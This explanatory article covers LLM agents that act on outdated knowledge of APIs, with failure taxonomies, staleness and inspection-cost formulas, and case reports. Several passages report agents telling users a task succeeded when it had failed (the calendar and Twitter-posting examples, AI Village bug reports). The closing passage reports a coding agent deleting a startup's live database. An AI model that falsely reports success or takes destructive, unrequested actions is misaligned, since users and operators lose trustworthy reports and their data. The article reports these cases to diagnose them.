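# Stale information and outdated API assumptions in LLM agents

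## How an agent comes to act on out-of-date knowledge of a service

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. An agent that arranges travel might search for flights, compare fares, book a seat and add the trip to a calendar. Most of those steps use a service that another organisation runs.

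Operators of services rename fields, retire old functions, raise prices and sometimes close a service down, but an agent's knowledge does not update to match. That knowledge may come from training data more than a year old, an old copy of a documentation page, or the agent's own notes. Drift is any change in a service's interface, behaviour or data after the agent learned about it. After drift, the agent may call a function or service that no longer exists. It may also get a wrong answer that looks right, and so tell the user that the job is done.

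*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. An agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field named `attendees`, as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field to `guests`. At the next request, the agent is given the new definition but still writes `attendees`. The service accepts the call, ignores the unrecognized field and stores a meeting without participants. The agent reports that it has scheduled the event. A second agent, with no earlier experience of the calendar, uses `guests` and succeeds.

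### Tools, interfaces and cutoffs

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. Each address within an API is called an endpoint. A weather service, for example, may have one endpoint for current conditions and another for forecasts. Most of these requests use HTTP, the protocol of the web. Every HTTP reply carries a status code, which is 200 for success and a number in the 400s or 500s for an error.

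A model relies on the program around it, often called the harness, to send requests. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and the harness runs the call and puts the result into the model's context, the text available to the model. The tool is usually a wrapper, a short piece of code that turns the model's call into an API request and the API's reply into something the model can read.

The model receives a tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the fields a call must contain and their types. A common way to offer tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side fetches the list and passes it to the model. The sample entry in the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is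 a tool named `get_weather` with one required field, `location`, which takes a city name or zip code. The entry does not identify the weather service behind the tool or indicate whether that service still behaves as it did when the developer wrote the description.

A model's knowledge beyond its context comes from training and is only as current as the training data, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The knowledge cutoff is the date after which that data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two such dates for the company's Claude models: a training data cutoff, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For a model released on November 24, 2025, the training data cutoff is August 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is May 2025. Anthropic lists the model's retirement as no sooner than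 November 24, 2026, by which time its reliable knowledge will be eighteen months out of date. According to Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a model's knowledge is solid on frequent topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. A model is therefore likely to know little about a small vendor's API, and may know almost nothing about a change made shortly before the cutoff.

### Where a stale belief can sit

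An agent's belief about a service is stale if it was once true but no longer is. Such a belief can be stored in five places, which differ mainly in who can correct it.

Out-of-date knowledge is hardest to correct when it is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A coding agent whose model learned a library in 2024 may call a function that the maintainers have since removed. Only someone who can retrain or edit the model can change the weights. Everyone else has to put current facts into the context, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that a model does not always follow correct documentation even when the context includes it.

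The operator's task prompt and the tool descriptions, which the model reads at the start of every run, can also be out of date. For example, a prompt may still allow 50 messages per hour even though the platform has cut the limit to 20. The operator can fix the prompt by editing one line, and the tool's author can fix the description, but each must first learn of the change. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) urges tool developers to revise descriptions whenever they revise the code. That advice does not cover cases where the service changes but the code of the tool that wraps it stays the same.

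Many agents also look things up in an index, a searchable copy of documentation pages. An index that a team built in March will still return the March version of a page in July, with no sign of its age unless the team stored the date. The team can rebuild the index, but the provider can correct only the original page. The original may also be unclear. In the API reference for Todoist, a to-do list service, and in two MCP servers for it, Xu and colleagues found that task priority 1 was the highest in some places and priority 4 in others.

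An agent that works over days or weeks keeps notes, and it may save skills, which are written procedures that it reuses in later tasks. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives Voyager as the clearest example, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores every routine that worked as runnable code. An agent that does the same with a commercial API saves a call as it worked on one day. If its notes say that participants go in `attendees` and the service renames that field, the note becomes false, and the provider doesn't know the note exists. Du warns that recalling stale information can be worse than recalling nothing. The agent can correct the note by comparing it with the current tool definition. The operator can also delete notes past a certain age, which Du lists among the simplest forms of memory control.

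Cached data and earlier observations can go stale within minutes. A client often keeps a copy of a reply (a cache) and uses it in place of a new request, and the agent's context holds every result it has read so far. A fare that the agent saw at nine may be gone when it books at eleven. The usual control is a time to live (TTL), which limits how long a client may use a stored copy. Under the caching rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the server sets the TTL in milliseconds, and the specification's sample tool list uses 300,000, or five minutes. The proposal to add this field describes it as a supplement to the notice that a server sends, only to subscribed clients, when its list of tools changes. A shorter TTL or a new fetch by the client doesn't alter a result that the model has already read, so the agent has to make the request again to get current data.

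Correcting the information in one place does not correct it in the others. In the calendar case, the tool definition was current, but the agent followed a stale belief in the conversation history.

### Loud and quiet failures

A tool call can fail loudly, by returning an explicit error, or quietly, by returning a well-formed but wrong result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a quiet failure as a response that has a success status but does not answer the request. Nothing in the response marks the fault, so finding it takes further queries or outside knowledge. In the experiments of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents invent answers mostly when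 a tool returns partial or misleading data, and tend to report the problem honestly when the tool refuses access.

How a stale belief comes to light therefore depends a good deal on what changed.

| Change in the service | Example | How the old call tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | A platform closes an endpoint or its whole API | Loudly, unless a wrapper hides the error |
| Renamed | `attendees` becomes `guests` | Loudly if the service rejects unknown names, quietly if it ignores them |
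| Same call, new behaviour | Priority 4 becomes the highest in place of 1 | Quietly |
| Same call, new data | A fare or a stock level moves | Quietly: a fresh call would be correct, the remembered result is wrong |
| New price or terms | A provider raises its fee or forbids automated posting | Quietly, until an invoice, a quota error or a blocked account |

Of the changes in the table, renaming has the least predictable effect. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten accepted at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200 and no warning. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. The other five rejected unknown names with an error. Whether an agent gets an error for using a wrong name therefore depends on how the provider designed the interface.

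When a service changes what a value means but not its format, an outdated call usually produces no error. If priority is an integer from 1 to 4 both before and after the change, the old call is still valid and a schema check cannot detect the change. Xu and colleagues test several changes of this type, in which the tool definition stays the same. In one, a weekday number that used to count from Monday now counts from Sunday, and in another, a duration changes from minutes to seconds.

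An agent can miss even the removal of an interface. A careful provider first announces a deprecation, a notice that the interface still works but developers should no longer use it, and shuts it down later. During the deprecation period every call succeeds, so an agent that learns only from the results of its calls will probably miss the warning. After the shutdown, calls return an error, but the error still has to reach the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should show the model execution errors, such as a failed API request, and may show it protocol errors. A call to a tool that no longer exists is a protocol error, so a client can follow the specification without informing the model. Programming faults add to the problem. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes a category of 18 issues in the handling of tool responses on their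 way to the host application.

### Stale beliefs, hallucinations and guesses

An agent can make a wrong call because it hallucinates, not only because its knowledge is out of date. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. By that definition, a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but not hallucinating, because its answer matches its training data. A model that praises the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed is hallucinating. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the term more broadly and counts outdated facts among the causes of hallucination. The narrower definition is more useful for repairing an agent because the two problems have different remedies. As Bang and colleagues argue,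 a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less, but declining adds no knowledge. Correcting a stale belief requires current information from outside the model.

A model's apparent confidence does not help to tell whether a wrong answer is outdated or was never true. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, on 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a football club or heads a government. One model named Tuchel, a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain, as the club's coach in 2026. For another club, it named a man who had never held the post. Confidence in the output could not separate the two kinds of error, but a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, separated them with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study used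 older models and facts unrelated to APIs. An operator who rents a model over the network usually cannot read its activations anyway, and has to check the model's answers against the service.

An agent can also make an untested guess without relying on outdated knowledge. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a commercial people-search service whose schema declares the seniority field only as text. The value `vp` returned 28,417 results and `vice_president` returned none, both with status 200. A caller that tries `vice_president` has made a sensible guess, but never finds out that the service did not recognize the value. Li and colleagues insist that the fault lies in the interface and that this is not a hallucination. The provider can fix it by listing the accepted values in the schema, so that software rejects any others. The caller can first test its guess on a query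 with a known answer.

When the researchers wrote a company size as `51-200` instead of the `51,200` that the same service expects, it returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as with no size filter. This is worse than an empty result, which may make a careful reader suspicious, because a large number of results looks plausible.

All three errors can look the same in a log, as a request with a name or value that the service ignored. Only the service's change history shows whether that name or value was ever correct.

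### A constructed example: the agent that heard nothing

In this fictitious example, a small theatre runs an agent that posts event notices to a community platform. Every evening the agent reads the replies, answers questions and sends the manager a one-line report. Its two tools, `post_notice` and `list_replies`, are wrappers around the platform's API. In spring about six replies arrive each day.

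1. In January the developer writes `list_replies`. A brief outage should not stop the evening run, so the code returns an empty list whenever the platform answers with any status other than 200. The tool description reads: "Returns replies to our notices. An empty list means there are none." *Chance to notice:* a test that feeds the wrapper an error and checks that an error comes out.

2. In March the platform announces that it will shut its API on April 30. It adds a notice to its documentation and writes to the address with which the developer registered. All calls still work. *Chance to notice:* someone reads that mailbox, or a scheduled job watches the documentation page.

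3. In late April the agent posts the notices for the whole summer. From May on it only reads. *Chance to notice:* a small test post each week, since `post_notice` passes errors on.

4. On May 1 the API begins to answer every request with status 410, "Gone". The website stays open and visitors go on replying there. The wrapper discards the status and returns an empty list. *Chance to notice:* the wrapper's log, where every single request now fails.

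5. That evening the agent reads the empty list, takes its meaning from the tool description and reports "No replies today". *Chance to notice:* a request for the replies to an April notice that had fourteen. An empty list there would expose the fault at once.

6. The next evening brings the same report. If replies arrive independently at an average of six a day, the probability of a day without any is e⁻⁶, about 1 in 400, and of two such days in a row about 1 in 160,000. *Chance to notice:* an alarm on the number of replies, which would go off by the second evening.

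7. In the third week the agent writes in its notes: "Summer notices draw no replies. No need to look for questions." Later runs start from that sentence. *Chance to notice:* a rule that every note must carry its date and its evidence, which here is a row of empty lists.

8. On June 14 a visitor telephones to ask why nobody has answered her question about wheelchair places. The manager opens the platform's website and finds some 270 unanswered replies. *Chance to notice:* the same look at the website on any day since May 1.

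The agent's stale belief was that `list_replies` shows what is on the platform, which was true until April 30. From this belief and the empty list, the agent inferred that there were no replies, which was never true in May. Because the reasoning was sound, a more capable model might have done no better with the same tool description and empty list, unless it thought to test the tool.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents in one continuously running agent system and divides the causes of such failures into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the fault and a concealer that hides it. Here, the trigger is the shutdown and the amplifier is the wrapper. The concealer is the description that treats an empty list as meaning no replies, together with the lack of any comparison with April. Wu considers it cosmetic to repair only the trigger, since another will always come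 from outside the system. If the theatre moved to a new platform but kept the same wrapper design, the next shutdown would produce the same reports. Wu also describes diagnostic tools that could not distinguish "nothing there" from "I was not allowed to look", and `list_replies` has that defect. The developer can fix it in a few lines by returning an error when the platform returns one, and an empty list only when the request succeeds and finds nothing.

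## Calculating how stale knowledge becomes and when a check is worth its cost

An operator who knows roughly how often a service changes can estimate how likely an agent's knowledge of it is to be out of date, and whether a check before a call is worth the cost. The rates and prices in the worked examples below are illustrative, not measured.

### The chance that a fact has changed

A breaking change makes a previously correct call fail or return a wrong result. Suppose that breaking changes to a service arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that a change is equally likely on any day no matter when the last one came. Divide the age *a* of the agent's knowledge into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in one slice is about λa/n, so the chance of no change in any slice is (1 − λa/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λa). The chance that the service has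 changed at least once is therefore

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−λa)

If λ = 0.2 per year, a service makes one breaking change every five years on average. When the agent's knowledge is 12 months old, the chance that it is stale is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. For an agent that uses ten such services, each changing independently, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

| Age of knowledge | One service has changed | At least one of ten has changed |
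|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 15% |
| 6 months | 10% | 63% |
| 12 months | 18% | 86% |
| 18 months | 26% | 95% |
| 24 months | 33% | 98% |

Some researchers give a half-life, the time after which the chance of a change reaches 50%, instead of a rate. It equals 0.693/λ, so a rate of 0.2 changes a year corresponds to a half-life of about three and a half years. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) fits half-lives to web pages refetched over seven days. Pages with live scores and prices had a half-life of 3 hours, and pages about company facts and policies had one of 16 days. Even pages that answered "timeless" questions, such as historical ones, had a half-life of 22 days.

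Pages about historical facts change every few weeks, even though the facts do not. When a small language model compared 396 pairs of old and new pages, it classified only 34.3% of the changes as affecting the answer. For an API, λ should likewise count only the changes that affect the calls the agent makes. A new optional field, for example, breaks no existing call.

### Copies refreshed on a schedule

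An index of documentation that a team rebuilds every T years is never older than T. If the agent's reads fall evenly over that interval, the share of stale reads is the average of 1 − e^(−λa) over all ages from 0 to T:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λa)) da = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, because a change comes, on average, halfway through an interval and the copy is wrong for the remaining half. With a weekly refresh and 0.2 changes a year, λT is 0.2/52, and about 0.2% of reads are stale. A monthly refresh gives 0.8% and a yearly one 9.4%. These figures assume that the refresh picks up the change, which it won't if the provider has not updated its documentation.

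The formula comes from research on search engines, which keep copies of web pages and must revisit the originals to check for changes. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) defines freshness as the share of copies that match their originals and derives an average freshness of (1 − e^(−r))/r, where r is the rate of change divided by the rate of refreshing, or λT. If a page changes once a day on average and the crawler visits it once a day, the copy is fresh 63% of the time. Keeping it fresh 80% of the time takes about two visits per change.

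To test whether changes arrive at random, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched what random arrivals would produce. But a daily crawl cannot distinguish several changes in one day from a single change, and four months is too short to learn much about anything that rarely changes, such as an API with one breaking change every few years.

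They also found that when the number of visits is limited, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change always gives a lower average freshness than visiting them all equally often. In their example, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day. The best plan never visits the page that changes most often, because its copy would go stale again almost at once. This holds only if all copies matter equally. An agent that buys flights needs current fares however often they change, so it should fetch them when it needs them instead of keeping a copy.

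A single TTL for everything an agent stores is also a poor choice. *ToolCaching* (2026) calls it either wasteful or unsafe, because an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks but a sensor reading only for seconds. In web crawling, the waste can be large. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that have not changed.

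### ChurnBench: an experiment on refresh and cache age

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) studied staleness in a simulated company that manages software licences. The simulator recorded 56,370 events in a ledger. Most were instances of software use, and the rest included new hires, reassigned licences, price changes and contract renewals. An agent then answered 180 questions on topics such as spending and possible savings, largely from stored copies of the company's data.

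Because the ledger holds every change, the researchers could compute the right answer for any date. They counted a wrong answer as a freshness error if it had been right when the system last refreshed the data, and as a reasoning error if it had not.

The experiment tested whether freshness errors grow with cache age, meaning the time since the system first built its copies. The agent made 7 errors at 1 day, 4 at 14 days and 4 at 28 days, so errors did not grow with age. The system refreshed user and licence data daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days, so even after four weeks its user data was only a day old. With refreshing switched off, errors at 28 days rose from 4 to 45, while errors at 1 day stayed at 7.

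This finding agrees with the formula, in which *a* is the time since the last refresh. Cache age matters only if nobody refreshes the cache. The errors at 28 days were distributed as follows:

| Data | Refresh interval | Errors with refreshing | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

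The copies of contract terms were the oldest, but they caused no errors in these runs because contracts rarely changed. User status changed often, but it caused no errors while the system refreshed it daily. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure to staleness depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change (λT in the formula).

The evidence for that product is indirect, because the experiment only switched refreshing on or off. The researchers name a trial with many different intervals as their next step. The error counts with refreshing on are also small, and the errors are not independent. Across the three cache ages, 14 of the 15 errors concerned prices and came from two types of question about spending, so a single price change may have caused several wrong answers. The researchers also had no public figures for how often prices change, so they set that rate by their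 own judgement.

ChurnBench also covers only one model and one invented company, and the 14-day run used a different model setting from the other two. Only the data changed, with no endpoints removed or fields renamed, so the benchmark does not measure how agents cope with a changed interface.

### When a check pays

A check costs a request, some extra model usage, a delay or a person's attention. It is worth making when

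(chance of staleness) × (share of stale beliefs the check catches) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Rules for deciding when a check is worth its cost are older than LLM agents. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* derives one for machines, using the penalty costs and the likelihood that an inspection finds an existing failure.

Suppose an agent's knowledge of a service is a year old, which gives it an 18% chance of being stale. Reading the current tool definition and documentation costs 2 cents and catches 90% of changes.

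- **A cheap, reversible call.** The agent adds an entry to a calendar that rejects unknown field names. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error, reads the definition and tries again, at an extra cost of 5 cents. Checking first would save 0.18 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.8 cents on average, which is less than the 2 cents it costs. The agent should simply make the call, since the error will tell it what it needs to know.
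- **A costly, irreversible call.** The agent buys a $300 ticket that it cannot return, and a changed date format would put the wrong day on it. Checking first saves 0.18 × 0.9 × $300, or about $49. Even if a weekly refresh had cut the chance of staleness to 0.2%, the check would save 54 cents, 27 times its cost.

With year-old knowledge, a 2-cent check pays for itself once the avoidable loss exceeds about 12 cents. But a check avoids no loss if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this point. In its example, an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago should use it unchecked for routine printed documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable.

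A higher loss does not always make a check more worthwhile. Suppose the agent can only act or decline, declining costs $10, and the check is right 90% of the time. Before the check, there is an 18% chance that the belief is false. This rises to 66% if the check finds the belief false and falls to 2.4% if it finds the belief true.

If a wrong action costs less than about $15, the agent should act even after a bad verdict, so the check is worth nothing. Above about $420, even a good verdict leaves an expected loss of more than $10, so the agent should decline without running the check. The check can be worthwhile only between those two amounts. A check that also supplies the correct value, as a current tool definition often does, is useful over a wider range because the agent can repair the call instead of abandoning it.

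Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a program that decides before each action whether to check, proceed or decline. In one simulated environment, the program spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same inputs, and neither allowed a harmful action. In a second environment, where they transferred only its core, it spent 21.3% less, but the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 30.5% under the static policy. The simulations supplied the losses and the reliability of each check, but an operator would have to estimate them.

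There may also be no efficient way to check whether a stored page is stale. Web servers can support conditional requests, which ask for a page only if it has changed since the copy was stored. When Mansoor and colleagues tried this on live sites, only 11.3% of servers returned a "not modified" response, and the requests took more than half a second on average.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) point out in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* that knowledge keeps ageing between the decision and the action. For an interface that changes every five years, a two-hour delay adds almost no risk. But if a fare has the three-hour half-life that Mansoor and colleagues found for fast-changing pages, it has a 37% chance of changing in those two hours. An agent that checks the fare when it chooses a flight should check it again just before it pays.

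### Quiet failures and the time until someone notices

The agent or its operator can react to a loud failure at once, but the loss from a quiet failure grows until someone notices. For a quiet failure, the loss in the rule is therefore L + vD, where L is the immediate loss, v is the further loss per day and D is the number of days until discovery. If each day of unanswered questions had cost the theatre with the event-posting agent $20 in ticket sales, the 44 days of silence would have cost $880. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* treats machines the same way, with a cost for each inspection and a running cost from failure until detection.

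Regular checks shorten the delay. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a failure under periodic inspection goes undetected for half the interval on average. If a check costs c and takes place every T years, the checks cost c/T a year and undetected failures cost about λvT/2 a year, with v now also per year. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimises the same kind of sum. Here the total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

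T = √(2c/(λv))

If there are 0.2 changes a year, an undetected change loses $20 a day ($7,300 a year), and a check whose result someone has to read costs $1, it is best to check about every two weeks, at a total cost of $54 a year. Daily checks would raise the total to $367, and quarterly checks to about $187.

Because of the square root, bad estimates have a fairly small effect on the result. An operator who estimates the rate of change at a quarter of its true value will check half as often as is ideal, but the total loss will be only 25% above the minimum.

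### Where the assumptions fail

Changes often cluster. A provider that rewrites its API may break several things within a few weeks and then leave it alone for years. Merimi and colleagues concede that facts change in bursts, though their model assumes a constant rate. Suppose that breaking changes come in pairs a few days apart, still at an average of 0.2 changes a year. The chance that year-old knowledge is stale is then about 10%, compared with 18% under the constant-rate formula. But after the first change of a pair, a second is nearly certain within days, while the formula puts the chance of one in the next week at 0.4%. An operator who has just found one change should check more often for a while.

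Services that an agent uses together may also change together. If its ten tools all depend on one platform and change only when the platform does, the chance that at least one has changed in a year falls from 86% to 18%. But a change then breaks all ten, including any that the agent might have used as a fallback.

Dependencies can also be hidden. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant picks a restaurant for the evening, and a power company then announces work at the substation that supplies the district, without mentioning the restaurant. A booking service that relies on another company's payment API has the same kind of hidden dependency, so the sum has to include that API's rate of change.

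The formula fits announced shutdowns worst because they happen on a set date, not at random. In the theatre example, the chance that the announced shutdown had broken the agent's calls was zero on April 29 and 100% on May 1. If an agent's operator never reads such notices, the date is effectively random to them, and the formula still estimates the risk fairly well. An operator who has read the notice can replace the tool before the shutdown date.

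## Case reports of agents and software caught out by changed services

The theatre's agent is fictitious, but companies and developers have published accounts of real agents that failed in similar ways. Most are short posts by the people who ran the agent, and several come from companies that sell a remedy. Some of the posts are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

### Agents that went on reporting success

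CueAPI, a vendor of software for running agents, describes a content agency that built an agent to post a Twitter thread every morning at eight. Twitter then changed how programs must authenticate, and its API began rejecting the agent's requests with status 401 (not authenticated). The agent logged the errors but did not act on them, and it recorded each run as a success. It posted nothing for two weeks, and the agency found out only when a client asked.

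CueAPI does not name the agency or date the events, so outsiders cannot confirm them, and the story helps promote the company's product. The mechanism is still believable. Twitter's API returned an explicit error, but the failure went unnoticed because the agent counted any finished run as successful.

*Your AI Agent's Dependencies Are a Ticking Time Bomb*, by FlareCanary, recounts a silent failure that a developer described in March 2026. The search field of a tool on an MCP server was renamed from `query` to `search_query`. The model still sent `query`, so the tool received an empty request and returned no results, and the agent told the user that it had found no matching data. The developer spent three hours looking for the cause. It is unknown how long the agent had been giving wrong answers before then.

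FlareCanary, which sells software that watches APIs for changes, blames MCP for ignoring unknown fields, but the server's author could have prevented the failure by marking `search_query` as required and rejecting any call without it.

SaaStr, which publishes advice and runs events for software companies, described a failure in its own agent. The agent was supposed to take in SaaStr's new articles and sessions as they appeared, but its intake shrank over several months. About two months before SaaStr wrote its account, the intake fell to a fraction of its earlier level. The agent's answers still sounded current, but staff noticed that they were slightly behind. Staff then logged in to the back end for the first time in months and traced the problem to a bug in the underlying platform, which the vendor fixed.

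SaaStr's staff believed that the agent's copy of their material was up to date. It once had been, but the scheduled refresh later failed without an error because some material still came in. A weekly count of new items would have shown the drop, much as an alarm on the number of replies would have helped the theatre.

None of these three agents detected its own fault. People found the faults through other sources of information: a client asked questions, a developer doubted an empty result, and SaaStr's staff knew what they had recently published.

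### Models and interfaces that stopped working

Even an agent without tools usually depends on an outside service, because its model runs on another company's computers. *Treat upstream catalogs as mutable* describes a failure in an agent that the developer yongrean runs to sort Gmail messages. The agent reached its models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API. One Tuesday afternoon, every cycle of the agent started to fail with status 404, "not found", because OpenRouter had removed the free version of Google's Gemma 2 9B model without notice.

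The program had a list of substitute models but used it only after errors for too little credit, an exhausted daily quota or too many requests. It had no rule for a model that no longer existed. The developer added one and made the program wait 24 hours before trying a missing model again.

The removed model is still the second of four entries in the post's substitute list. With the new rule in place, it should cause the agent at most about one failed request a day, so an outdated name does little harm if the program is designed to handle some names failing.

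A product's chat feature went down for three hours when its calls to a deprecated Anthropic API stopped working, according to *a deprecated API took down our chat for 3 hours* (2025). The feature had used the API for months to count tokens, the small units of text in which model providers measure usage. The developers soon found the failing call and the deprecation notice they had missed. Moving to the current API was simple, but their build system then rejected code it had previously accepted, and they had to fix that before they could release the repair. They concluded that they needed automated monitoring of deprecations at all their model providers.

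Teaching material goes out of date in the same way. In December 2025 Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash-live-001`, a model for live conversation, but the notebooks of an online course on building voice agents still called it. In January 2026 a learner reported that the exercise no longer worked and that he could not change the model's name himself. Another learner could not run the first notebook and wondered whether the API had been deprecated. The course's staff replaced the model within days of the report. The loss was small, but beginners had to work out whether they or the course had made the mistake.

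In *Your agent writes deprecated model calls*, Ben Minor describes running a program he wrote to search code for models and APIs that are about to be shut down. It found `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` in three of his live applications, days before Anthropic was due to retire that model on June 15, 2026. His other tools had not warned him because they check the list of installed packages, and a model's name is just text in the code.

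Minor argues that coding agents cause this problem by writing whichever model name was current when their training data ended. He does not show that an agent wrote the name in his three applications, and he is promoting his own program. His point about package checkers holds whether or not an agent wrote the name.

### Shutdowns with a date

Providers often announce a shutdown well ahead. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs, which programs used to search the web, on August 11, 2025. According to PPC Land (2025), it had announced the retirement on May 12, giving developers 91 days' notice. The shutdown applied to every pricing tier, disabled existing installations and closed the service to new customers. The alternative cost 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land, so budgets based on the old price were also out of date.

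Three months' notice may be enough for a developer who reads it, but a model's training data may not include it. The Claude model released in November 2025, for example, has a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025, the month of Microsoft's announcement. A coding agent that uses this model without looking anything up could still recommend Bing's API long after it closed.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave developers a year's notice that it would remove its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, on August 26, 2026. An application that nobody maintains will break whether the notice is three months or a year.

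An announced date can also change. O'Reilly reports that Gene Kim, who writes about running IT systems, had planned ten days of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. A US government export control order took the model down eight days early, in the middle of a running agent session. The date was correct when Kim made his plan. A user who depends on a particular model therefore needs a substitute ready by the published date at the latest, and may need it sooner.

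### Advice from an outdated page

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents within a week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept customers from paying, opening their accounts or seeing prices for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an old internal wiki page.

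Amazon does not say which incident this was, what was wrong on the page, how old the page was or what damage the mistake caused. It is therefore unclear whether the wiki caused the six-hour outage.

Amazon and the press also disagree about the role of AI more generally. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that passage before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It blames the wiki incident on its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have.

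Roytburg quotes Amazon as blaming advice from "an agent", but the wording on Amazon's own page is "an AI tool". In both versions, the advice from an outdated page affected the live website only because an engineer followed it. Human approval is a weak safeguard against stale information if the approver has no more recent source than the AI.

In TechRadar's *The accountability gap behind one of AI's biggest risks*, the chief executive of Storyblok, a company that sells software for managing web content, describes how an AI overview directed him first to a sold-out product and then to a discontinued one. He argues that outdated pages used to do less harm because employees knew which ones to distrust. A model lacks that knowledge, he says, although Amazon's case suggests that employees sometimes lack it too.

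### Beliefs that last in an agent's notes

AI Village is a public project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the project ran 19 models on 16 goals between April and December 2025. The review shows how a false belief about a service can persist once an agent has written it down, though it describes no agent that kept planning to use a closed API.

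Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that each session starts with a prompt that includes the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long, it replaces the file with a summary. The summary can keep a conclusion but omit the observations behind it.

During a contest to run an online shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the results in its memory as faults in the website, so it came to expect more of them. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product and published a plea for help. Its complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. Claude Opus 4 won the contest with a profit of $126.

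Other agents in the Village made similar mistakes. During a week of debates, 48% of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced, according to the timeline published by AI Digest, which runs the project. A language model wrote the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest's site warns that they may contain errors, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

Gemini's belief was wrong from the beginning, not stale. But a note about a real fault would also make an agent keep avoiding a working service once the provider had fixed the fault. Stale beliefs can therefore make an agent too cautious as well as too trusting. The cautious errors may be harder to spot, since the agent makes no call that could fail.

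Tekofsky also reports that agents in late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote of "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The agent had the correct date and day count (the project began on April 2), but it thought they were part of a simulation. An agent that is given the current date may therefore not treat it as real. Tekofsky mentions no harm from this belief.

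She calls the Village's events existence proofs because they show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often. She asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would also have come to distrust the website. The project's records cannot show this, because the project ran only one copy of each model, with a single memory.

### PocketOS: an assumption that nobody had checked

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 25, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026).

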